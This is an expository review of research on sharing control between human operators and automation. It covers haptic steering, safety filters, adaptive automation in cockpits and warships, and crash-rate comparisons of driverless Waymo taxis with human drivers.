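Melman's drivers also went faster with the assistance, averaging 113.3 km/h instead of 105.7. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation, which means that people respond to a safety aid by changing how they drive and so lose part of its benefit. The assistance brought an improvement of 1.3 centimetres, but at the higher speed these drivers would have needed about 15% more distance to brake. Melman and colleagues prevented the increase in speed by gradually weakening the assistance above a set speed. Because a simulator poses no real danger, it may exaggerate how much drivers adapt.

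### When the machine fails or gives up control

Supporters of haptic shared control value it mostly for what happens when the automation fails. In 2008 Flemisch and colleagues simulated a sensor failure just before a curve, without warning. Drivers who had been steering with the machine stayed in their lane, while every driver who had handed over the steering went off the road. This is the clearest result in favour of sharing, but the experimenters chose about the worst possible moment for the failure. The experiment can't show how often such failures happen, or whether people would still be steering actively after months of faultless assistance.

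Shared torque can also make an announced handover more gradual. In *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* (2020), Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues had 30 people do another task while a simulated car drove itself. The drivers then had to take over and steer around a stationary car that was five or seven seconds away. Each driver did ten takeovers in which manual control returned abruptly and ten in which the machine kept helping through the wheel.

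With the machine's help, drivers turned the wheel more slowly and kept more distance from the stationary car lengthwise, but passed closer to its side. Van Dintel and colleagues suggest that the motor steadied the steering but slightly hindered drivers from taking their preferred path. Drivers' ratings of the two methods did not differ significantly. Merat and colleagues found that steering can take more than half a minute to settle after an abrupt handover, so steadier steering is worth having, but this experiment doesn't show that it prevents collisions.

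Whether a driver shares or trades control with the machine sometimes depends on programming. George and colleagues tested both arrangements through the steering wheel, in an experiment where the automation failed to detect a motorcyclist. In the traded version, the machine's torque dropped to zero if the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres, and the machine began to steer again after the driver had eased off for a second. In the shared version, the motor kept applying torque while the driver corrected it.

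After each run, the 24 drivers rated how well the car had understood their intentions. Ratings were lower when the driver and motor had pulled against each other more. In comments, drivers disliked resistance to their steering but welcomed gentle guidance in the direction they already meant to go. George and colleagues treat these results as preliminary, partly because the drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university community. The researchers had also deliberately built simple versions of both methods to bring out the contrast.

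### Abbink against de Winter

In the 2022 debate, Abbink argues that trading control, not automation itself, causes people to lose awareness and skill and to rely too much on automation. Drivers who keep steering stay in practice and can feel when the machine is reaching its limits. He accepts that trading works in aviation, but thinks drivers have too little training and time for it. He would therefore use shared control as long as the driver is responsible for catching the machine's mistakes. Once a carmaker is willing to take responsibility while its system is driving, he too prefers trading.

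De Winter replies that sharing brings small gains in tasks that machines already do better alone. If the aim is to stay in the middle of the lane, there is no need to involve a person. He also expects new problems. When a machine begins to change lanes and the driver wants to stay, they will push against each other through the wheel, and no program can always predict what a driver intends. A driver who follows the machine's path feels almost no torque, and so may not know whether the system is on. Drivers who find the pulling annoying will switch the system off. Even the benefit to skill is doubtful, since studies of motor learning have found that physically guiding people's movements can hamper learning.

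They also disagree about which systems to compare. Abbink leaves out emergency braking because it acts only when a person could no longer respond in time. De Winter objects that this removes the most successful example of traded control. He is right that emergency braking belongs in any general argument about whether machines should take control, but its success is weak evidence in favour of the long periods of automated steering that Abbink criticises.

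Abbink's case depends on the claim that steering keeps a driver's mind on the road as well as their hands on the wheel. Petermeijer, the third author, finds this plausible but points out that there is little evidence for it. Reminders to keep hands on the wheel did not prevent the crashes in Trent Victor's test-track experiments, which suggests that touching the wheel is not enough. However, those drivers were only supervising and did not share the steering. De Winter's case depends on automation failing so rarely that its mistakes kill fewer people than human errors do, and he supports this claim with a calculation.

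### Checking the collision estimate

De Winter estimates that 1,000 emergencies would lead to 10 collisions if the machine steered alone, 55 with a stiff shared wheel and 228 with a soft one. He bases this on collision rates from a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, in which 48 people drove at 60 km/h. A pedestrian, deer or vehicle entered the lane about one second ahead, and the machine steered to avoid it. For a third of the drivers, the experimenters disconnected the steering wheel from the car during the manoeuvre, leaving only the machine to steer. The others shared control with the machine through a wheel with a soft or stiff motor.

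Each driver met eight obstacles with the automation working properly, then did a final run in which it failed. For half the drivers, it did nothing when an obstacle appeared. For the other half, it swerved into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle.

| Arrangement | Collisions when the machine worked | When it swerved for no reason | When it did nothing | De Winter's estimate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
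| Machine steers alone | 0 of 128 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 10 |
| Stiff shared wheel | 6 of 128 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 55 |
| Soft shared wheel | 29 of 128 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 228 |

De Winter assumes that the machine works in 99% of emergencies and swerves into traffic in the other 1%. For the soft wheel, this gives 990 × 29/128 + 10 × 3/8, or 228 failures per 1,000 emergencies. The other two figures are also correct. Each arrangement had only eight false swerves, so the failure rates for those are very imprecise, but this hardly affects the estimate because they apply to just 10 cases in 1,000. Nearly all the difference between the arrangements comes from drivers who resisted the machine when it was steering them to safety.

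He adds that the machine alone would still do best if it failed in 25% of emergencies. It would, but only narrowly, with 250 collisions against 254 for the stiff wheel and 264 for the soft one, and differences that small are meaningless with so few failures.

A bigger problem is that the false swerves did not happen in emergencies. They happened on a clear road, and a car spends almost all its time in situations where it has no reason to swerve. The number of false swerves therefore depends on how far people drive, and it isn't a percentage of emergencies. If F is the number of false swerves for every 1,000 real emergencies, and the machine handles the real ones properly, the expected collisions are

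- machine alone: F
- stiff shared wheel: 47 + 0.875 × F
- soft shared wheel: 227 + 0.375 × F

With 10 false swerves, the machine alone is by far the safest, as de Winter says. Above about 360, the soft wheel is safest. With 10,000, the machine alone would cause 10,000 collisions and the soft wheel about 4,000. Ten thousand false swerves would mean ten for each real danger, the same ratio as in the earlier example of a collision detector, although a car that swerves that often should not be sold. The safest arrangement depends on the false-activation rate, which the experiment did not measure.

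The estimate also lacks a figure for people steering without help. As a rough guide, drivers hit 12 of the 24 obstacles (50%) in the runs where the machine did nothing, compared with 23% when the soft motor was working. They had been told to expect help, so drivers who expected none might have done better. Still, sharing control did not necessarily cause the soft wheel's 228 collisions, since many drivers might have crashed without help.

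Bhardwaj and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion than de Winter. A stiff motor protects against the driver's mistakes but makes it harder for the driver to correct the machine's. They suggest stiffening the motor when the machine detects an emergency with high confidence and softening it otherwise. This would work only if that confidence is justified, since the motor would also be stiff during an unnecessary swerve made with high confidence.

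### A proposed division

Petermeijer proposes choosing between trading and sharing control according to how complicated the surroundings are. He favours trading on motorways, where automation can usually detect a problem in advance and give early warning. Where the automation's limits are harder to predict, he favours sharing, because a driver who is already steering can correct a mistake at once. In the most complicated places, such as a crowded city centre, he expects the driver would have to steer alone.

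This fits the takeover experiments, but it is a hypothesis. Petermeijer based his curves of each method's performance against complexity on his expectations, not on measurements. The boundaries will also move as automation improves.

Testing it would require running the same automation under each arrangement on roads of different complexity. Petermeijer and colleagues began this comparison in a 2022 test-track study, in which the automation steered very close to a parked car. With traded control, taking over switched the automation off. With shared control, drivers could steer further away while the automation stayed on, but they had to push against the motor. They preferred shared control, though a preference in one situation is weak evidence about safety.

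### Changing only what safety requires

Some recent designs, called safety filters, try to avoid the choice between a stiff and a soft machine. They leave the operator's command alone while it is safe and otherwise change it as little as possible. The simplest kind does nothing until the last moment when recovery is possible, then takes over completely, as Auto GCAS does in a fighter jet.

Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, built a filter that acts earlier and more gently. Filters of this type choose the command closest to the driver's that satisfies

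h(next moment) ≥ (1 − α) × h(now)

Here h is a safety margin, which is positive as long as the car can avoid a crash, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.1, the margin may shrink by at most a tenth at each step, so a driver who heads for the edge of the track gets small corrections well before reaching it. If α is 1, the margin only has to stay at or above zero, so the filter can step in much later. Oh and colleagues' filter learned its safety margin from three weeks of simulated driving, so it did not need equations describing how the car moves.

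They tested it with 83 people in a racing simulator. One group had the gentle filter, another had a filter that overrode the driver at the last moment, and a third had no help. Drivers with the gentle filter almost never left the track or hit another car. They had significantly fewer such failures than unassisted drivers, but not significantly fewer than drivers with the last-moment filter. They did report more control, comfort and satisfaction than the last-moment group. Comfort can affect safety indirectly, since people switch off systems that annoy them, but a few minutes of simulated racing can't show whether they would keep this one on.

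Limiting the machine's effort can also reduce its benefit. In *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors*, Wu, Zhao and Yu (2025) simulated a machine that helps adjust a car's speed before it changes lanes. The machine's command is added to the driver's instead of averaged with it, and a penalty on the machine's effort limits how much it contributes. As they raised the penalty, the machine's share of the total control effort fell from about 75% to below 43%. The car behind kept a slightly steadier speed with a light penalty than with unrestricted assistance, but with the heaviest penalty its speed varied more and lane changes took longer. The drivers were mathematical models, so the study shows how this trade-off can arise but not what balance real drivers would prefer.

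A filter can also avoid averaging a left and a right command into a path that hits an obstacle. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints*, describe each obstacle by its edges and require the vehicle to stay beyond at least one of them. The filter picks whichever safe option needs the smallest change to the user's command, so someone already steering left will normally pass on the left.

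In the user study, 66 people guided a simulated robot through a maze with a joystick. With the filter on, nobody collided, and participants finished faster and felt more in control than without it. One participant reported choosing shorter and more aggressive routes because of the help. People who had used the filter first were slower when they later steered without it, which may mean they had come to rely on it.

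Bolder steering did no harm in this maze because the program had the position of every wall and an exact model of how the robot would move. A car's sensors can miss a pedestrian, and the filter then can't correct the driver. If drivers have grown used to its corrections and speed up, as drivers in Melman's study did with shared torque, they will reach that pedestrian going faster than they would have without the filter.

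## Changing the split to suit the operator's condition

The safety filters respond to where the vehicle is heading, regardless of how tired the driver is. Adaptive automation can also respond to the operator's condition. It gives more help to a pilot who is struggling and returns some of the work to one who has too little to do.

Such a system repeatedly measures something about the operator or the task, estimates how much help the operator needs, and changes the machine's share of the work to match. Nobody can directly measure how overloaded a pilot is, so designers have to find a substitute.

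The US Air Force began work in the early 1980s on the Pilot's Associate, a system meant to adjust a cockpit's displays and automation to the pilot's needs. Miller and Dorneich (2006) count more than 15 major programmes that later used its methods, in at least five countries and at a cost of at least $240 million.

### What sets off a change

Designers have tried several triggers, whose weaknesses de Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, discuss. Each trigger errs in its own way:

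| Trigger | Example | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | A missile comes within a set range and the crew has not responded | Ignores how the operator is coping, and misses events that nobody listed in advance |
| Task performance | The operator answers alerts more slowly | Real work gives few data points, and response times vary widely anyway |
| Brain or heart signals | Brain activity suggests low engagement | The body reacts late, and signs of strain may only mean that someone is working hard and doing well |
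| Model of the operator | Software estimates workload from the number of objects on a radar screen | The model may not fit this person today |
| The operator's own request | The operator presses a button for help | An overloaded person may never get round to asking |

Critical events trigger both automatic emergency braking and Auto GCAS. Each system responds to one danger that the operator has missed, which de Greef and Arciszewski call local aiding. In what they call global aiding, the machine temporarily takes over part of the work because the operator has too much to do. Global aiding is much harder to time, because there is no single moment when a busy operator becomes overloaded.

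Laboratory researchers often measure performance by adding an artificial second task and watching when people start to neglect it, but a warship's crew can't take on extra tasks just to be measured. De Greef and Arciszewski instead had the officer and the computer separately identify every nearby ship and aircraft. When their identifications increasingly differ and the officer takes longer to respond to the differences, the officer is probably falling behind. The designers combine these signs with a count of the objects present, giving more weight to hostile or unidentified ones.

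In a simulator test with eight members of the Dutch navy, an adaptive system clearly improved performance, though the participants felt no less busy. Because it was compared with a system that did not adapt, the benefit may have come from the extra help, regardless of when it was given.

### Switching back and forth

A loop with a single threshold can pass a task back and forth repeatedly. Suppose the machine takes over a task whenever the operator's workload rises above 70 on some scale and returns it when the workload falls below 70. The operator is at 75, and the task accounts for 20 of those points. When the machine takes the task, the workload drops to 55, so the machine gives it back. The workload then returns to 75, and the machine takes the task again.

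The usual remedy is two thresholds. If the machine takes the task above 70 but returns it only below 45, it keeps the task at 55 and the switching stops. The gap has to be larger than the relief the machine provides, which is 20 points here. But a wide gap also keeps the operator away from the task for longer, which is how people end up out of the loop.

The evidence on how much harm rapid switching does is less clear than Inagaki suggests. He took an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley to show that very short cycles disrupt performance. But Prinzel (1998), in *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram*, reports that the six pilots in that experiment tracked a target best with the shortest cycle, 15 seconds. Short cycles may have helped tracking and hurt something else. When Prinzel and colleagues tried the same cycle lengths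 with nine people, tracking was again best at 15 seconds, but the participants found that cycle harder work.

Even a well-designed loop may take a long time to settle. Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* found no strong evidence that the division of work stabilised within 30 minutes. In a separate experiment, Lagu compared performance and heart rate as triggers for reallocating either all or part of the work. Using heart rate to reallocate part of the work led to more than twice as many errors as the other three combinations, which did not differ significantly from each other. Whether heart rate is a good trigger therefore depends on whether it triggers full or partial reallocation.

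### Does the timing matter?

People with an adaptive system get more help and more variety than people without one. If they do better, either could be the reason. To show that the timing of the help matters, an experiment needs a control group that gets the same amount of help at times unrelated to its needs.

NASA's brain-signal experiments used such controls. Electrodes on the scalp picked up electrical activity, and software divided it into theta waves (4–8 cycles per second), alpha waves (8–13) and beta waves (13–22). It then calculated

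engagement = 20 × beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Beta waves tend to accompany alertness, while alpha and theta waves tend to accompany relaxation or drowsiness. The system made the person do a tracking task by hand when their engagement fell below their own baseline, and automated the task when engagement rose above it. Some early experiments compared this rule with its reverse, which pushed engagement to extremes, so they could show only that a sensible rule beats a deliberately bad one.

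Prinzel ran a stricter test with 36 people, who used a joystick to track a target while counting high-pitched tones. For 12 of them, their own brain signals controlled the switching. Another 12, the yoked control group, each got the same sequence of switches as someone in the first group. The last 12 had switches at random times. The first group made significantly smaller tracking errors than either control group and reported a lower workload. This is good evidence that timing can matter, at least for one simple task.

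A later experiment did not reproduce the benefit. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues added two tasks, managing fuel and watching for faults that an automatic system had failed to correct. They analysed data from 36 students, half of them yoked controls whose timing came from somebody else's brain activity, and found no significant difference in performance or workload. Timing based on a student's own brain activity did seem to help those whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency about automation, because they remembered more instrument readings than similar students in the control group. With so few people in each subgroup, this difference could easily be chance.

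In 2007 Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell reported more encouraging results from a simulated task with uncrewed aircraft. A neural network, trained on signals from the operator's body, detected periods of high workload and triggered help. Performance improved significantly more than when help came at random, and more still when the researchers set the trigger level for each operator. Such a system is harder to put in a family car than in a military control station because it has to learn each person's signals.

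Other well-known experiments often cited in support of adaptive automation don't test the timing. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people track a target, manage fuel and monitor an automated engine display during three 30-minute sessions of simulated flight. Everyone was poor at noticing when the automation failed. In the middle of the second session, some people had to do the engine task themselves for ten minutes. After the automation was turned back on, they detected significantly more of its failures than people whose engine task had stayed automated throughout.

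The experiment tested two rules, returning the task either to everybody or only to people who had been monitoring badly. Both worked, which suggests that the benefit came from spending some time on the task rather than from choosing the right moment. A driver might get the same benefit from steering by hand for ten minutes in every hour. But the effect may not be reliable, since a later experiment with 60 people found no significant benefit from returning a monitoring task halfway through.

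In 2004, David Kaber and Mica Endsley also tested a fixed schedule, automating a task for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. More automated time left people freer to monitor something else. Performance on the main task depended more on how much of the work the machine did while it was on than on how long it was on, and was best when the machine did relatively little. Because the schedule did not respond to the operator, the experiment does not show whether adapting control to the operator works better than alternating it on a fixed schedule.

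### Better on ordinary days, worse when it fails

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments and found that as machines take on more of a task, people's routine performance improves and their workload falls, but they cope worse when the machine fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Performance during failures declined most when the machine began to choose or carry out actions rather than only analyse information.

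*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an earlier experiment by Endsley and Kaber with 30 people. Participants benefited most from automation that carried out actions for them, as long as everything worked. When the automation failed, they found it harder to recover because they had been removed from that part of the work. Performance was also significantly worse when human and machine came up with options jointly than when either did so alone.

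A machine that rarely fails can cause a similar problem. In a second experiment by Bailey and colleagues, people caught 91% of the failures of an unreliable monitoring system but only 80% of the failures of a more reliable one.

Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off holds for experts doing complex work. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning did not find it among professional nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. Christopher Wickens and colleagues, including Onnasch, replied in 2020 that the experiment had not properly tested the effect. The dispute matters for aircraft because most of the laboratory participants were far less experienced than an airline crew.

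Adaptive automation could escape the trade-off, but merely alternating between high and low automation doesn't do it. Suppose that half of an operator's hours are busy. With little automation, the operator makes 10 routine errors per 1,000 busy hours and 2 per 1,000 quiet ones. With a lot of automation, these fall to 3 and 1, but the number of machine failures that the operator misses rises from 2 to 6 per 1,000 hours. These invented figures give the following totals:

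| Arrangement | Per 1,000 busy hours | Per 1,000 quiet hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always little automation | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Always a lot | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Half of each, whatever the workload | 10.5 | 5.5 | 8 |
| A lot when busy, little when quiet | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |

Only the arrangement that follows the workload does better. But the example assumes that busy operators catch machine failures as well as idle ones do, and they probably don't. An adaptive system automates the most when the operator is busiest and has little attention to spare for checking it. If high automation leads to 9 missed failures per 1,000 busy hours and 3 per 1,000 quiet ones, the average is still 6, but the adaptive arrangement's total goes back up to 8 and its advantage disappears.

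Parasuraman and colleagues found that regular spells of manual work made operators better at spotting failures afterwards, which could restore the advantage. The experiments on timing mostly measured tracking and workload, so they can't show whether adaptive systems reduce the harm when automation fails.

### Who should choose

Some researchers call a system "adaptive" only if the machine can change the split, and "adaptable" if only the operator can. In their second experiment, Bailey and colleagues let students automate the tracking task for ten seconds by pressing a key. Each of these students had a yoked control, who got the same help at the same times without asking for it.

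| Average result | Own brain signals decide | Yoked control | Operator decides | Yoked control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 29.8 | 28.1 | 33.6 | 27.2 |
| Fuel management error | 159.8 | 146.3 | 182.8* | 127.7 |
| Automation failures detected | 87% | 77% | 89% | 82% |
| Instrument readings recalled | 68% | 61% | 64% | 71% |
| Reported workload | 58.6 | 63.3 | 73.5* | 60.5 |

*Significantly different from its yoked control.

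Students who chose when to get help managed the fuel worse and felt busier than people whose help was timed to suit someone else. Their workload was also significantly higher than that of students whose brain signals did the switching, but their performance was not significantly worse. Bailey and colleagues argue that deciding when to ask for help is an extra task, which fits Rouse's case for letting the machine start the transfer.

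The students who asked for help most often tracked worst. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to the distraction of asking, but people who were already tracking badly had more reason to ask. Most students used the automation only about 7% of the time, and ten seconds of help may have been too short to be worth asking for. A driver who can switch on lane centering for an hour has a much easier decision.

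Later comparisons of machine-chosen and operator-chosen changes have had mixed results. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies published since 2013. In one, overall performance was better when the machine chose, but people who chose for themselves had better situation awareness, trusted the system more and reported a lower workload. Bailey and colleagues had found the opposite for workload. In another study, which simulated tracking vessels from a submarine, neither arrangement could maximise performance while preserving awareness. The review also cites Gloria Calhoun, who concluded in 2022 that direct comparisons favour letting the operator choose.

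According to the review, operators who choose the level of automation themselves tend to change it as little as they can, and may notice too late that they need help. One suggestion is for the machine to alert the operator that more help is available and leave the choice to them. This saves the operator from monitoring their own performance, but it still takes a moment of attention, which a driver may not have in an emergency.

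### How much has left the laboratory

Saghafian and colleagues started with 7,591 publications on automation and remote operation. Only 44 used the term "adaptive automation", and 14 of those contained empirical findings. Six were about cars and five about aerospace. The evidence that adaptive systems outperform non-adaptive ones was inconsistent, and most of the research on automation's effects was done under normal conditions rather than during breakdowns. The outcomes in the review are mainly task performance, workload, awareness and trust. This evidence is much weaker than the crash records that support automatic emergency braking.

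The search missed relevant work that used other terms. Some products already respond to the operator's condition. Cars with driver-monitoring cameras warn drivers who look away, and Garmin's Autoland can take over when it detects signs that the pilot is incapacitated. But a warning doesn't shift any of the driving to the car, and Autoland takes over only once, in an emergency. Neither is evidence for the more ambitious idea of continually adjusting the machine's share of the work as a healthy operator becomes more or less busy.

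### When faulty help distorts the measurements

An adaptive system also has a weakness that a fixed one lacks, because the machine's help affects the measurements that determine how much it helps. For example, an autopilot might give itself more authority when the pilot is working hard. If a fault makes it push the nose down, the pilot pulls back. The system detects that the pilot is working harder and increases its own authority, so the pilot has to pull harder still. Here the fault would increase the system's authority, whereas MCAS kept acting on false data with authority its designers had fixed.

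Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, analyse a version of this problem and propose a remedy. They measure workload by how far and how fast the pilot is moving the controls:

workload = (pilot's command)² + (rate of change of the command)²

Their safety filter keeps this workload between two limits by adjusting the machine's help and leaving the pilot's command unchanged. The lower limit is needed because a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the situation. In their previous method, the limits depended on the aircraft's actual motion. If faulty help gradually pushed the aircraft off course, the limits shifted too, so the filter kept allowing the faulty help.

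The new method runs a second simulation alongside the real flight, in which a model of the pilot flies the same aircraft without help. The limits follow the workload of this unassisted pilot, so a fault in the assistance can't move them. Another rule keeps the real aircraft close to the simulated one:

weighted difference between the real and simulated states ≤ η

where η is a number that the designer chooses. Turning the assistance off always satisfies these rules, so the filter always has at least one permissible option. The proof assumes that the pilot can fly the aircraft stably alone, in which case any difference between the two dies away once the help stops.

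Uzun and Yildiz tested this in a computer simulation of an F-16 following a changing pitch angle. A mathematical model played the pilot, and there were no human participants. They compared the tracking error with that of the same model flying without help:

| Assistance | Change in error without the filter | Change in error with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working properly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifts steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
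| Stuck at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Pushes the wrong way | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter removed most of the harm from every fault and made the excessive assistance helpful. But it also removed more than half the benefit of assistance that was working properly. A larger η would allow more help but also more harm, so the right setting depends on how often the assistance fails. If it almost never fails, the filter may remove more benefit than harm.

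The method also requires knowing what an unassisted pilot would be doing at that moment. In the simulation, the computer had the exact path the pilot was trying to follow and a pilot model whose skill never changed. A real pilot may decide to go somewhere else, or fly differently after ten hours on duty. If the model is of a fresh pilot, the limits will be wrong for the tired pilot whom adaptive automation is supposed to help.

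When the assistance goes wrong, the filter protects the aircraft by giving the pilot more of the work. This is sensible if the pilot can fly safely alone. If the pilot has passed out, turning off the assistance would leave nobody flying the aircraft, so it would need another machine that could fly it to safety.

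## Vehicles with no driver and people on call

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has carried paying passengers in cars with no driver since 2020. If these taxis crash less often than any car with a driver, the safest arrangement may be one that rarely shifts control between human and machine. But Waymo still employs people to help when its cars encounter something unfamiliar.

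### What happens when the car is unsure

When the software can't interpret a scene confidently, the car slows down or stops and sends a question to a remote assistance agent. The agent looks at the camera images, then answers the question or suggests a path. The car still does all the steering and braking, and Waymo says its software can reject the advice.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person works the steering and pedals over a network. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told the US Senate it has never done this on the road. Some of its American staff can move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but they had done so only in training. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Tesla lets its staff drive remotely at up to 10 mph. Network delay matters much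 more for remote driving. A car at 30 mph travels four metres in 300 milliseconds, a delay that some researchers consider dangerous. Waymo's average one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to agents in the United States and 250 to agents in the Philippines, which hardly matters when the car has already stopped.

With remote assistance, the machine still handles everything that has to happen within seconds, and people help with unfamiliar situations once there is time to think. The remote agent doesn't have to grab a wheel or recover a feel for the car, so a slow answer usually causes a delay rather than a crash. Strictly speaking, control never shifts, because the machine keeps authority over the driving while the human takes over part of interpreting the scene.

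The car's software determines when to call a person, so it has to detect when it needs help. If it mistakes a flooded road for a wet one, the flooding won't trigger a request. The car also has to be able to stop safely while it waits for help.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need help. Markey's office asked seven operators, and all of them refused to say. Waymo's staffing figures set a rough limit on how many cars can get help at once. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which together drove over four million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). If the cars average 15 mph, about 1,600 are moving at any moment, so agents watching one car each could cover fewer than one in twenty of them. This is far less human supervision than partial automation requires, though agents could still be handling a great many requests for help.

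Philip Koopman, who researches automated vehicle safety, argues that the car and its remote assistant should be judged together (Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*). Waymo's crash records already reflect the performance of both, because agents were on call during the miles they cover.

### The insurers' study

The best independent comparison of driverless Waymos with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from IIHS, the insurers' research body. It covers four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. The comparison was difficult mainly because the two groups report crashes differently. Operators of automated vehicles had to report almost any contact to the US government, while people fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police.

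The three researchers started with 1,692 reports from all operators and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, weren't really crashes, or happened while a person was driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and didn't display a well-known company's name. At least two researchers had to agree. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents and included both groups in their count. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymos.

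The Waymos had driven about 50 million miles without a driver, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, which makes Waymo's 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The cities differed a lot:

| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
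| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The Austin result provides almost no evidence, because human drivers would also have had about two crashes over that distance. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate there could be anywhere from about 87% lower than the human rate to nearly four times as high. The mix of cities doesn't explain the overall reduction, which is still 67% when each city's human rate is weighted by Waymo's mileage there.

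The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgment about which crashes people would report. Driverless Waymos had 372 incidents, and counting them all would put their rate at 7.4, well above the human rate. But the two rates would be equal only if the researchers were wrong about 139 of the 308 incidents they left out. They found signs of police involvement in only 16% of the incidents they had judged too minor to report. If that share holds for driverless Waymos, adding those incidents back would still leave Waymo's rate about 44% lower than the human rate. Misjudging many incidents could therefore shrink the benefit but is unlikely to remove it.

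In two-vehicle crashes, Waymos hit the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 13 times, 40% below the human rate, though that difference was not quite statistically significant. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% below the human rate. But about half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

Teoh and colleagues list other limitations. Waymo supplied its own mileage. Nearly half of its crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and nobody has the mileage figures needed to adjust for this. The San Francisco comparison covers a region that includes Oakland, where Waymo did not operate. The study also excludes freeways, because driverless Waymos did not use them at the time.

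No one died in the Waymo crashes, but this isn't informative yet because human drivers would have only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles.

### Newer figures and other companies

Waymo's own published comparison covered 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas by June 2026, again excluding freeways. It uses the method that Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, applied to 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed 2025 analysis.

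| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes, probably because a driverless car can avoid hitting the vehicle ahead but can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

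Waymo's estimate of how often human drivers would have had injury crashes is higher than the institute's in some cities. For Phoenix, Teoh and colleagues give 1.33 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo gives 1.95. Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which accounts for the whole difference. For San Francisco the figures are 1.27 and 6.71, and the same adjustment would raise the institute's figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from Waymo giving more weight to the dense streets where its taxis drive most, since crashes are more common there.

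This weighting is reasonable, since a taxi in central San Francisco shouldn't be compared with a car in a quiet suburb. But it affects the result a lot, because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. Using 1.9 for San Francisco and leaving the other cities unchanged would lower the overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 71%. Waymo's crash rate would still be much lower than that of human drivers, so that conclusion is more certain than the exact percentage.

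Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors because operators must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Teoh and colleagues counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox. Without mileage, we can't tell from these counts which company is safer.

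Waymo's record is evidence only about Waymo, because some competitors may be much worse. US regulators are investigating 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas involving vehicles run by Avride, another taxi operator. Some of the vehicles hit stationary objects. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* notes that a person was monitoring the automation in every crash.

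### Would an attentive driver do as well?

The human rate in these studies covers drunk, tired and distracted drivers, many of them in old cars. Waymo defends this choice by saying that it shows what happens when its taxis replace driving as it is now. But to find out whether a driverless car is the safest option, we need to compare it with the best alternative, perhaps an attentive person in a new car with automatic emergency braking.

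An insurance study gets part of the way there. Di Lillo and colleagues, working at the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results:

| Compared with | Claims for property damage | Claims for bodily injury |
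|---|---|---|
| All human-driven vehicles | −88% | −92% |
| Recent models with modern driver assistance | −86% | −90% |

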